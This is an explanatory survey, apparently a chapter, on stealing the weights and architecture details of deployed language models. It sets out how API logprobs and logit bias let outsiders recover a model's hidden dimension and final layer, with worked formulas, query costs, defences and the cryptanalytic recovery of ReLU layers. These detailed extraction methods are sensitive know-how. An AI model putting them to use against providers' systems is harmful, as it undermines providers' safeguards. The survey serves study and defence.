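# Extracting the weights and internal states of deployed AI models, and where safety guarantees should sit

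## What a deployed model hides and what it exposes

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and large models have billions of them. The weights and the architecture (the arrangement of the computation) together determine what the model computes. A company that offers such a model to the public usually keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers use the model through a chat window or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send it text and receive its output. Model extraction means using access to a deployed model to recover its weights or to build another model that copies its behaviour.

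Many developers withhold the model's design too. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training method, and Google withheld the size and architecture of PaLM-2. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) note in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that people commonly justify this secrecy on grounds of competition, because the models are expensive to train, and safety, because a model is easier to attack when more information about it is available. Successful extraction weakens safeguards to the extent that they depend on outsiders not knowing about the model.

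### From text to probability

Suppose a user sends the words "The opposite of hot is". Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The LLaMA models that Meta released in 2023 have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has about 100,000. The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information between positions in the text, a step called attention, and then transforms the vector at each position. The vectors passed between layers all have the same length, called the hidden dimension, or h. In the LLaMA family, h ranges from 4,096 to 8,192.

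These intermediate vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states. The weights stay the same from one request to the next, whereas activations belong to one particular input and the server can discard them afterwards. A model also has far more weights than it has layer outputs for a single token. *SLEM* (2026), a paper on merging components of language models, describes a model with 8.3 billion parameters, 24 layers and a hidden dimension of 2,048. Each token produces 24 layer outputs of 2,048 numbers each, or about 49,000 numbers in all. Someone who reads the activations learns about one user's text and how the model processed it, while someone who copies the weights can run the model on any text.

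To predict the next token, the model takes the hidden state at the last position after the last layer, a vector g of length h, and multiplies it by a final matrix W:

z = W · g

W has one row for every token in the vocabulary, so z has one entry for every token. Each entry is a logit, the raw score for that token being next. In the smallest LLaMA model, W holds 32,000 × 4,096 numbers, about 131 million out of roughly 7 billion weights. Since h is much smaller than the vocabulary, the vectors z for all prompts lie in a space of at most h dimensions. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, and Carlini's group independently used this fact to recover the hidden dimension of commercial models. Carlini's group also recovered W itself for some of them, up to a change of coordinates.

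A function called softmax then turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, "cold", "warm" and "blue", with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The logarithm of a token's probability is its logprob, here about −0.41 for "cold". Adding the same number to all three logits would not change the probabilities, so even a complete list of probabilities determines the logits only up to an added constant.

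The software then chooses a token. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) describes how commonly used APIs do this. The software divides the logits by a number called the temperature and applies softmax. It then keeps only the most probable tokens, either a fixed number of them (top-k) or enough to reach a given total probability (top-p), rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and draws one at random. In the example above, a temperature of 2 would lower the probability of "cold" from 67% to 51%. The software appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one.

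The user of a typical chat service sees only the input text and the final output text. The provider withholds the weights (including W), the activations of every layer, the logits and, in most cases, the probabilities. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, which providers may withhold too. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one problem. Customers can see how many tokens were used and are charged for them, but the API returns their content only as a summary or as an encrypted block that the customer's program can pass back with the next request.

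A model reduces an internal vector of thousands of numbers to a few probabilities and then to one word, but some of the vector's information can survive in the highest logits. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images, and compared how much information about the image could be read from the internal vectors and from the highest logits alone. The top logits revealed details of the image that were irrelevant to the question, in some cases as many as direct projections of the full internal vector did. An interface that returns only a few scores may therefore reveal more than its designers intended.

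### Kinds of access

An analysis of an attack has to start by specifying the oracle, meaning exactly what the attacker may send and what comes back. The main cases differ as follows.

| Access | What the outsider controls | What the outsider sees | What normally stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | The prompt | Text, and how long it takes to arrive | Weights, activations, logits, probabilities, often the reasoning |
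| API with logprobs | The prompt, often the temperature, sometimes a bias on chosen tokens | Text, and logprobs for some tokens | Weights, activations, most of the probabilities |
| Fine-tuning service | The prompt and a set of training examples | Output of the altered model | Weights, both before and after the change |
| Model on a phone | The device | Whatever the device's protections fail to cover | Whatever encryption or secure hardware does cover |
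| Open-weight model | The whole computation | Weights, activations, logits, reasoning | Often the training data |
| Physical access to the server | Some of the surroundings of the computation | Power use, emissions, memory traffic | Depends on the hardware |
| Administrator access to the server | The machine and its software | Weight files, and the activations of other people's requests | Only what the hardware shields from administrators |

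The second row covers a wide range. OpenAI's documentation page *Create chat completion* describes a generous version, with logprobs for up to 20 of the most probable tokens at each position, a temperature between 0 and 2, and a "logit bias" between −100 and 100, which the service adds to the logit of any token the customer chooses. Not every model supports all of these. OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for the September 3, 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra says the model supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature. Liu and colleagues compared several providers and found that probabilities were unavailable for GPT-5 and Claude, limited to the top five tokens on Microsoft's Azure service, and available for the top 20 tokens for GPT-4 and Gemini. OpenAI has since scheduled GPT-4's shutdown for October 23, 2026.

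*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly different account: most commercial APIs return one logprob for each token the model produces and no longer allow logit bias. Access varies by provider and model and changes over time, so a claim about "API access" means little unless it names a model and a date. Newer interfaces clearly expose less, but they still reveal some information about a model's architecture. Using only single logprobs, Ellis and colleagues estimated the hidden dimension of 32 open models with an average error of 23%. They then combined that estimate with response times to make rougher estimates of the number of layers and parameters.

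A fine-tuning service lets a customer influence a model's weights without seeing them. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model further on them, and the customer queries the altered model through the API. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. According to its announcement, organisations that had never used the service lost access on May 7, 2026, and remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

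When a model runs on a phone, its weights are stored outside the provider's premises. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) are particularly concerned about phones and other small devices because an attacker may hold the hardware. They judge it impractical to recover all the parameters of a model with billions of them through reverse-engineering. But if the weight file sits unprotected in the phone's storage, an attacker can just copy it.

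Nobody needs to extract the weights of an open-weight model, because anyone can download them. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that one such model has exactly 31,749,975,232 parameters and breaks that total down by component. Outsiders can only guess at these details for closed models. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, developers who run gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, also receive its raw chain of thought, which the company's hosted models do not provide.

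An administrator of the server, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, may be able to copy the weight files, which is called weight exfiltration. Someone who can only observe the machine has to use side channels, meaning information that a computation leaks as it runs, such as its timing or power consumption. Carlini and colleagues excluded side channels from their analysis by assuming a perfect oracle, one that reveals nothing beyond its answers. Real services reveal more than that, even remotely. OpenAI's API by default adds random characters to the messages in which it streams an answer, to even out their sizes, because an eavesdropper on the network might otherwise learn something from the sizes.

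### What an extractor may want

"Stealing a model" can mean several different things. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) supplied the distinctions that most later work uses. Suppose a hosted model O labels photographs and gets one in twenty wrong, and an attacker builds a copy C. An attacker who wants accuracy needs C to label photographs at least as well as O, but C need not repeat O's errors. Accuracy is the probability that C(x) = y, where y is the correct answer for input x. Fidelity is the probability that C(x) = O(x), so a copy made for fidelity should reproduce O's errors too. At the limit of fidelity, which the paper calls functional equivalence, C(x) = O(x) for every possible x. The strictest aim is to obtain the parameters themselves.

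Rounding errors affect attacks on real networks, so *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) defines an approximate form of equivalence. Two models are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the set.

Whether an attacker needs accuracy or fidelity depends on what the copy is for. A competitor who wants a cheap substitute needs accuracy and can use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Some developers allege that rivals have done this on a large scale. An attacker who wants to prepare an attack on the original model needs fidelity. They can study the copy at leisure to find inputs that make it misbehave, then try those inputs on the original. More of the inputs will work on the original if the copy matches it closely.

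Fidelity is much harder to reach, and in the worst case infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some small networks require an enormous number of queries. They construct a two-layer network of width 3k whose output is zero except on about one in pᵏ inputs, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take. An attacker has to find one of those inputs. With 8-bit inputs (p = 256) and k = 10, the network has a width of only 30, yet the search takes about 10²⁴ queries. They also show that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general, even with both sets of weights, which means that no efficient general method is known.

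These theorems give a provider limited reassurance, because they show that some networks resist extraction but not that any particular trained model does. The same paper also recovers the weights of trained two-layer networks directly from their outputs.

### Recovery up to symmetry

Even a perfect attack of this kind leaves something undetermined. Consider a network that takes one number x and has two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by a weight, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation that goes by the name ReLU. The network multiplies each neuron's result by an output weight and adds the two:

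f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x + 1) + 5 · ReLU(−x + 3)

For x = 1 the first neuron contributes 9 and the second 10, so the output is 19. Now swap the neurons, moving each one's three numbers together:

f(x) = 5 · ReLU(−x + 3) + 3 · ReLU(2x + 1)

The list of parameters in memory has changed from (2, 1, 3, −1, 3, 5) to (−1, 3, 5, 2, 1, 3). The output is still 19, and it is also unchanged for every other x, because the order of terms in a sum makes no difference. An attacker therefore cannot determine from queries which list the provider stores. A change to the parameters that leaves every output the same is called a symmetry. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the reordering symmetry for a layer of any width. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that a layer of d neurons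 has d! equivalent orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons.

Rescaling is another symmetry, besides reordering. In the example, multiplying the first neuron's incoming numbers by ten and dividing its output weight by ten gives 0.3 · ReLU(20x + 10), which still contributes 9 when x = 1. This works because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, which isn't true of some other activation functions. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many more symmetries, including one in the attention step of a transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models. Attention compares "queries" with "keys", and the weights that produce them affect the comparison only through their product. One can therefore transform one set of weights by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the other.

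Recovery up to symmetry means recovery of everything except such differences, which hardly limits an attacker. The recovered network behaves exactly as the original does, and Jagielski and colleagues point out that whoever holds the copy can inspect its internal representations and mount the attacks that require full access to a model. The existence of many equivalent versions gives no protection, since an attacker can use any one of them.

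### Three foundations for safety

Developers and researchers have proposed three ways to keep a deployed model safe. The first is to keep its weights, activations and hidden reasoning secret, so that outsiders cannot copy the model, strip out its safeguards or search its internals for weaknesses. The second is to add filters, which are separate checks that block or reroute the model's inputs or outputs. OpenAI's API, for example, lets a customer have a moderation model score or block both the prompt and the answer. The third is to rely on a property of the model that someone can check, such as a mathematically proven bound on its output for a given range of inputs, perhaps together with attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which program or model it is running. Each should be judged by how much protection remains if the weights leak.

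## Recovering the final layer from output probabilities

The last step of a language model's computation is z = W · g, where g is the final hidden state, W is a weight matrix and z is the vector of logits. An outsider who collects enough outputs can recover the hidden dimension h, and then W up to a change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues did this to commercial OpenAI models, with the company's permission, and published the method in March 2024. OpenAI and Google had changed their APIs by then, so what they found applies to the earlier APIs. The results remain the clearest case of outsiders recovering weights from a commercial language model through its ordinary interface.

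### Why outputs reveal the hidden dimension

Take a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. The rows of its final matrix W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three prompts produce three hidden states, and W turns each of them into four logits:

| Prompt | Hidden state g | Logits z = W · g |
|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
| Second | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4, −2) |
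| Third | (1, −2) | (1, −2, −1, 3) |

Each logit comes from one row of W. For the first prompt, the third row gives 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 and the fourth gives 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1.

Suppose an outsider sees only the right-hand column. The third vector is the first minus the second. A fourth prompt would also give some combination of the first two vectors, because every output depends on only two hidden numbers. In this model, the third logit always equals the sum of the first two and the fourth equals their difference, so no prompt can produce the logits (0, 0, 1, 0).

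A full-sized model works the same way. If the logit vectors from n prompts are the columns of a matrix Q, and the hidden states behind them are the columns of a matrix H, then Q = W · H. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Since W has h columns, the rank of Q cannot exceed h. It equals h as long as W and H both have rank h, which fails only if the hidden states, or the columns of W, span fewer than h dimensions. The attacker therefore sends random prompts until each new logit vector is a combination of earlier ones, then counts the independent vectors to find h.

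Rounding complicates the count, because an output that should be an exact combination of earlier ones will miss by a little. Attackers deal with this by using the singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix:

Q = U · Σ · Vᵀ

The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the space of logits. The diagonal entries of Σ, the singular values, measure how far the data extend along each direction. For the toy model, the singular values are 6.71, 3.87 and 0, so the outputs fill two dimensions. With real data the zeros become small positive numbers, so the attacker looks for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next.

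On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop in singular values after 2,047 values. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, no drop appeared. They tried six open models, and in five the estimate was exact or off by one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768. That model uses only 757 directions at its default numerical precision, and the rest appear, with very small singular values, at higher precision. The method therefore measures the dimensions a model uses, which may be slightly fewer than it was designed to have. Compressing the weights of Llama-7B from 16 bits to 8 or 4 made no meaningful difference.

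### From the dimension to the matrix

The same factorisation gives the attacker most of what there is to know about W. Keep only the h large singular values and multiply both sides of the equation by V. The result is Q · V = U · Σ, and since Q = W · H,

U · Σ = W · (H · V) = W · G

The attacker has computed the left-hand side, which equals the secret matrix W multiplied by an invertible h × h matrix G. The attacker doesn't know G because it depends on the hidden states, which the attacker has not seen.

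In the toy model, one could double the first column of W, making its rows (2, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (2, −1), and halve the first entry of every hidden state. Every prompt's logits would stay the same, so the two versions could not be told apart by their outputs. For example, the first prompt's hidden state would become (1, 1), but its logits would still be (2, 1, 3, 1).

To test the recovery on open models, Carlini's group chose the G that best aligned the recovered matrix with the true one and measured the remaining error. The root-mean-square error per entry ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0006 across the six models, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix.

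W is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B it has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, about 262 million, or 0.4% of the parameters. The unknown G has 67 million entries. The method also can't recover the layers before W, because the computation just below W is nonlinear and the argument about linear combinations no longer applies. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of learning this one layer. They thought the hidden dimension was more informative because it tends to correlate with a model's total size.

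### Rebuilding the logits from five probabilities

The argument so far assumes that the attacker sees every logit, but no commercial API known to Carlini's group returned them all. OpenAI's API returned logprobs for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers set a logit bias on up to 300 tokens, for example to ban or force a word. An attacker could use this bias to push any token into the top five and read its logprob.

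That logprob does not directly give the original logit, because the bias also changes the total by which softmax divides. The way around this is to compare two tokens in the same answer. Let R be the token that is most likely without any bias, and add a bias B to some other token i. Write N for the new softmax total, which the attacker does not know. The API then returns

yᵢ = zᵢ + B − log N

y_R = z_R − log N

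Subtracting the first line from the second removes N, and rearranging gives

z_R − zᵢ = y_R − yᵢ + B

The published paper has a minus sign before B in this formula, but it should be a plus according to the definitions, as the toy model confirms. Its first prompt has logits (2, 1, 3, 1), so R is the third token. Adding a bias of 10 to the fourth token changes the logits to (2, 1, 3, 11), and the API would return logprobs of about −8.0005 for the third token and −0.0005 for the fourth. With the plus sign, the formula gives −8.0005 + 0.0005 + 10 = 2, which is the true difference between the two tokens' original logits, 3 and 1.

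R occupies one of the five places in each answer, so each query yields four logits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an attacker needs 25,000 queries to get one complete logit vector, and more than h such vectors to recover the matrix. Finding the dimension h alone takes far fewer queries, because slightly more than h logits per prompt are enough. The number of queries therefore grows with h² for finding the dimension, and with h times the vocabulary size for recovering the matrix.

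Solving for all five tokens at once, without a reference token, should in theory take fewer queries. Carlini's group found that in practice it took more, 0.64 per logit instead of 0.25, and recovered 11.5 bits of precision instead of 23. The calculation subtracts nearly equal numbers, which magnifies rounding errors. Finlayson and colleagues, who developed the attack independently, had the same problem and also went back to using a reference token.

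Finlayson's group also found that OpenAI's API did not always return the same probabilities for the same request, perhaps because copies of the model were running on different hardware. The group told the versions apart by leaving the two most likely tokens unbiased and comparing their logprobs. A bias on other tokens lowers both logprobs equally, so the gap between them stays the same and identifies the version that answered. Each answer then had room for only three new tokens, and the attacker also had to collect answers from several versions.

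An attacker can also recover logits from a more restricted API, but this takes more queries. Suppose the API returns the logprob of only the most likely token, and the only logit bias it allows is −1. In the three-word example from the previous section, "cold" had a probability of 67%, "warm" 24% and "blue" 9%. Lowering the logit of "warm" by 1 raises "cold" to 79%. The proportional rise depends only on the probability of "warm", so the attacker can calculate that probability even though the API never returns it.

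An API that returns no probabilities still leaks information about the logits if it lets users add a bias to chosen tokens. With the temperature at 0, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit. The attacker raises the bias on another token until the output switches, and the bias at that point equals the gap between the two logits. Searching for one gap at a time took about 10 queries per logit. An improved version that biases many tokens at once took 3.7 queries per logit and recovered 18 bits of precision. Each response is just one of the candidate tokens, which limits how much information a query can yield. From this limit, Carlini and colleagues calculated that any method would need at least about half as many queries as theirs.

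### What the attacks recovered

Carlini and colleagues say they found the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs of commercial models. They notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024.

With OpenAI's approval they tried the attack on five models that were available on January 1, 2024:

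| Model | Hidden dimension | Queries and cost to find it | Error in recovered W | Queries and cost to recover W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million, $1 | 0.0005 | under 20 million, $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million, $2 | 0.0007 | under 40 million, $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million, $2 | not carried out | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million, $200 | not carried out | under 400 million, $2,000 (estimate) |
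| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million, $800 | not carried out | under 400 million, $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The paper states in one place that the attack on the full matrix worked for all five models, but according to the notes to its results, the team ran it only on ada and babbage, to keep the other three models' weights secure. The direct evidence for recovering W from a commercial model therefore comes from two small, old models. The GPT-3.5 figures for recovering W are extrapolations, though the same method had correctly measured those models' hidden dimensions.

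The logprobs from ada and babbage also revealed that both models used LayerNorm rather than RMSNorm. Nearly all language models use one of these methods to rescale the hidden state just before multiplying it by W. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes one dimension, and later adds a fixed vector, which hides the loss. RMSNorm skips the subtraction. If an attacker subtracts the average output from every output, the fixed vector disappears, and the measured dimension falls by one for LayerNorm but not for RMSNorm. It fell by one for both ada and babbage.

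Finlayson and colleagues attacked a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo between February 1 and 19, 2024. They collected nearly 6,000 complete outputs and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They took this as an upper limit on the model's hidden dimension and guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because designers often choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only make the measured dimension larger. About 500 bad outputs would explain the excess. Outsiders cannot check the guess because OpenAI kept the GPT-3.5 figures private. On even weaker evidence, Finlayson and colleagues suggested that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, as most known models with that hidden dimension do.

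They were more interested in what customers could do with the space of possible outputs, which they called the model's image. Anyone who knows the image can fill in a complete output from part of one. In the toy model, the first two logits determine the other two. For a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, they estimated that this would reduce the number of API calls needed for each further output from at least 20,000 to about 800.

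The image also identifies the model, because two models almost never share one. A customer could use the image to check what a provider is serving. If the logits for a prompt change while the image stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the image changes too, the provider has altered the final layer. Finlayson's group thought these benefits outweighed the harm and suggested that providers might choose to keep the leak.

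### The ellipsoid

Normalisation narrows down the unknown matrix G. After rescaling, and leaving aside some adjustments that W can absorb, every hidden state has the same length, so the hidden states lie on a sphere in h dimensions. Multiplying by W stretches and rotates that sphere into an ellipsoid, and the logits lie on this ellipsoid.

Suppose the toy model normalised its hidden states to length 1, so that they all lay on a circle. An attacker who guessed the version of W with the doubled first column would have to halve the first entry of every hidden state. The hidden states would then lie on an ellipse, so the attacker could reject the guess. But rotating the hidden states would leave them on the circle. The attacker can therefore use the ellipsoid to rule out every wrong stretch, but no rotation or reflection. In a full-sized model, this removes about half of the h² unknown numbers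 in G.

Further queries cannot resolve the remaining ambiguity in W, because rotating every hidden state in a transformer and adjusting each layer's weights to compensate leaves all the outputs unchanged. Carlini and colleagues proved this for the common transformer designs. They suggested that low-precision storage might offer a way around this limit. Providers often store weights in 4 or 8 bits, so each entry can take only a few values, and in principle only one version of W would fit. Finding it is NP-hard in general, although particular cases may be easier.

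Fitting the ellipsoid is feasible for small models. Carlini's group did it for a model with 14 million parameters. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) recovers W up to a rotation in a noise-free toy model with h = 64, with an error no larger than floating-point rounding. For large models, the fit takes an extremely large amount of computation. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) relies on this difficulty in proposing that the ellipsoid be treated as a signature that a model leaves on every complete set of logprobs it produces.

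To check a signature, the verifier reverses the final layer's transformation and tests whether the resulting vector has length 1. Finlayson's group tried this on outputs from four open models, Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss. They first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the other models' images, in effect forging the simpler signature from their 2024 paper. The ellipsoid test still identified the true source every time, by a margin of several orders of magnitude. It even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the last checkpoint saved before it.

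A forger without the weights would have to find the ellipsoid from outputs. The equation for a general surface of this type in h dimensions has h(h + 3)/2 coefficients, and the forger needs about one output for each. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost at OpenAI's prices of September 16, 2025:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Outputs needed | Cost of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
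| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, if priced like GPT-4 Turbo | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

Computing time is the greater obstacle. The forger has to solve for about h² unknowns at once, where h is the hidden dimension, and the time grows with h⁶, so doubling h multiplies it by 64. Finlayson's group timed the calculation on 64 processors for dimensions from 8 to 256. Extrapolating from those timings, they estimated that a typical 70-billion-parameter model, with a hidden dimension of 8,192, would take thousands of years. They offered this estimate only as a guide to intuition. That dimension is 32 times the largest they timed, so the extrapolation multiplies the measured time by about a billion. Graphics processors did not help because the calculation needs too much memory, and approximate methods were too inaccurate.

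The paper compares the scheme to a message authentication code, in which two parties use a shared secret key to confirm that a message is genuine. In its example, the law requires providers to deposit their ellipsoids with a trusted third party. If a user sues over a harmful output and the provider denies having produced it, the third party can test the logprobs. A forger could still splice together genuine outputs from different conversations, because the signature covers one token position at a time. A provider could also erase the signature by altering the outputs.

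The scheme is less secure than ordinary cryptography. The work needed to forge a signature grows only as a power of h, and nobody has proved that a forger must find the whole ellipsoid. The scheme also depends on keeping the weights secret, because anyone who has them can derive the ellipsoid and sign anything.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to remove the logit bias. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic, which had never offered one, was not vulnerable. Removing it would deprive developers of a tool they use to keep a model's output in a fixed format, steer its style or imitate the effect of fine-tuning.

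A provider could offer a block-list instead of logit bias, which would let customers ban tokens but not promote them. Carlini and colleagues thought this would stop the attack. That seems right only if the service calculates logprobs before it applies the list. If it calculates them afterwards, banning "warm" raises the probability of "cold" by an amount that depends on how likely "warm" was, just as a bias of −1 does.

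OpenAI and Google restricted the use of logit bias and logprobs together. OpenAI, for instance, stopped logit bias from affecting the top logprobs it returned. Customers keep both features and lose little. Carlini's group estimated that the attack is about ten times cheaper when both are available together, so the restriction makes it more expensive but still possible. Finlayson and colleagues were less reassured, because once somebody has paid to learn a model's image, others can reuse it. Each further output then requires finding only about h logits instead of one for every token in the vocabulary, which is about 24 times fewer when h = 4,096 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

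Adding noise to the logits makes them less useful to honest customers, and it protects W better than h. The noise has to be the same each time a prompt is repeated, or an attacker could average it away. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but the attack still recovered the hidden dimension of 64 exactly at every level tested, including noise as large as the typical logit. Real models may behave differently, but the pattern makes sense because h depends only on where the singular values drop, while W depends on the exact numbers.

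An attacker needs at least h logits for the same prompt, so a provider could set a rate limit that allows fewer biased queries per prompt than it takes to get them. But the limit must not depend on the model's true h, or it would reveal h. Since one attacker can open many accounts, the provider would also have to store and pool every customer's queries, which creates a privacy risk for the other customers. Software that looks for suspicious patterns of queries would avoid a fixed limit, but attackers have often evaded such detectors in other settings.

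To mislead attackers, a provider can also make the model's hidden dimension look larger than it is. It adds columns to W that are perpendicular to the real ones and small enough to barely affect the predictions, then feeds them random numbers. Carlini's group made GPT-2 Small look as if it had a hidden dimension of 1,024 instead of 768. This measure does not limit what the API returns.

Changing the architecture would remove the weakness itself. The final step could use a nonlinear layer wider than the vocabulary, so that the outputs no longer fit into a small space. Such a layer would be very large, because its number of weights grows with the square of the vocabulary size, and it would presumably make the model slower or more expensive for users. Finlayson's group pointed to existing designs without the bottleneck, but adopting one means training a new model.

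### What the main APIs return in late 2026

The models in these experiments are old. OpenAI scheduled one of them, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, to shut down on September 28, 2026. OpenAI still documents both logprobs and logit bias, but cautions that some models, particularly newer reasoning models, may not support them.

The restriction on logprobs is tied to reasoning. Customers can set how much a model reasons before it answers, and some models allow "none", the default for GPT-5.2 according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. In a thread on the company's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported that several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the chosen token, in tests that included requests with reasoning set to "none". Requests for the logprobs of alternative tokens were less reliable. GPT-5.1 returned up to five, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned server errors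 when asked for two or more, although one developer later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for 20. Some other GPT-5 models rejected such requests with a message that reasoning models do not support logprobs. In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user dates that policy back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

GPT-6 Astra returns no logprobs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists reasoning levels from "low" to "max", with no "none" setting. OpenAI gives the same range for GPT-6.1 Sol, but includes "none" for GPT-6.1 Terra. That setting alone does not show that Terra returns logprobs.

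Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to logprobs, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds. However, the 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues also lists some probabilities for Gemini.

A customer who sees only 20 probabilities cannot carry out the attack on W without a way to move other tokens into the top 20, which the logit bias provided. Even so, Fedzechkina and colleagues could use only the top 20 scores to predict irrelevant details of an input image better than chance. The published method for recovering the final layer exactly needs a combination of features that OpenAI and Google restricted in 2024. Carlini's group warned that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature or top-k, might also leak logits, and GPT-6 Astra does not let customers set the temperature either.

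## Recovering the layers beneath the last

Factoring a matrix of outputs does not reveal the layers beneath the last, because they include nonlinear steps. Researchers have still recovered the inner weights of small networks, sometimes almost to the limit of numerical precision. Cryptographers have done much of this work, treating the network like a cipher they can query with chosen inputs and the weights like its secret key.

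### Kinks in a ReLU network

The simplest targets are networks built with ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Consider a network with one input and one neuron:

f(x) = 2 · ReLU(3x − 6)

The value 3x − 6 is negative when x is below 2, so the output is 0. When x is above 2, the output is 6x − 12. The graph therefore has a kink at x = 2, where the slope jumps from 0 to 6.

An attacker who sees exact outputs can locate this kink with four queries. Both f(0) and f(1) are 0, so the graph is flat on the left. On the right, f(4) = 12 and f(5) = 18, so the line there has slope 6. The two lines cross at x = 2, which is the kink. In a network with more neurons, the attacker also checks the output at the crossing point. If it differs from the prediction, there is another kink nearby and the attacker searches a shorter interval.

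The kink determines the neuron's threshold (2) and the product of its two weights (3 × 2 = 6), but not the 3 and the 2 separately, because 1 · ReLU(6x − 12) is the same function. This is the rescaling symmetry described earlier.

With more inputs, a kink also reveals the proportions of the incoming weights. Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(3x + 4y − 6) and the network again multiplies the result by 2. At a point where the neuron switches, the slope changes by 6 along the x direction and by 8 along the y direction, so the weights' sizes are in the ratio 3 to 4. Along the diagonal, where x and y increase together, the slope changes by 14, but it would change by only 2 if the weights had opposite signs.

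Neurons in the second layer also leave kinks, but when plotted against the original inputs, the boundary along which such a neuron switches bends wherever a first-layer neuron switches. An attacker who has recovered the first layer can calculate that layer's output for any input. The second-layer boundary is flat when plotted against those outputs, so the attacker can use the same method to recover the second layer, and then each later layer in turn.

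### The sign problem

A kink does not show which side the neuron is active on. In the one-neuron example, the neuron is inactive on the flat side, but in a larger network the other neurons add their own slopes, so neither side need be flat. Suppose the slope rises from 4 to 10 at x = 2. The neuron could be 2 · ReLU(3x − 6), which is active to the right of 2 and adds 6 to a background slope of 4. It could also be 2 · ReLU(6 − 3x), which is active to the left of 2 and subtracts 6 from a background slope of 10.

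The attacker has to determine the sign of every neuron in a layer before moving to the next. A layer of 64 neurons has 2⁶⁴ possible combinations of signs, or about 18 billion billion. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern attacks to a 2020 paper by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov. The attack in that paper recovered the weights up to sign with a polynomial number of queries, meaning one that grows as a fixed power of the network's size. But it guessed the signs, which takes exponential time.

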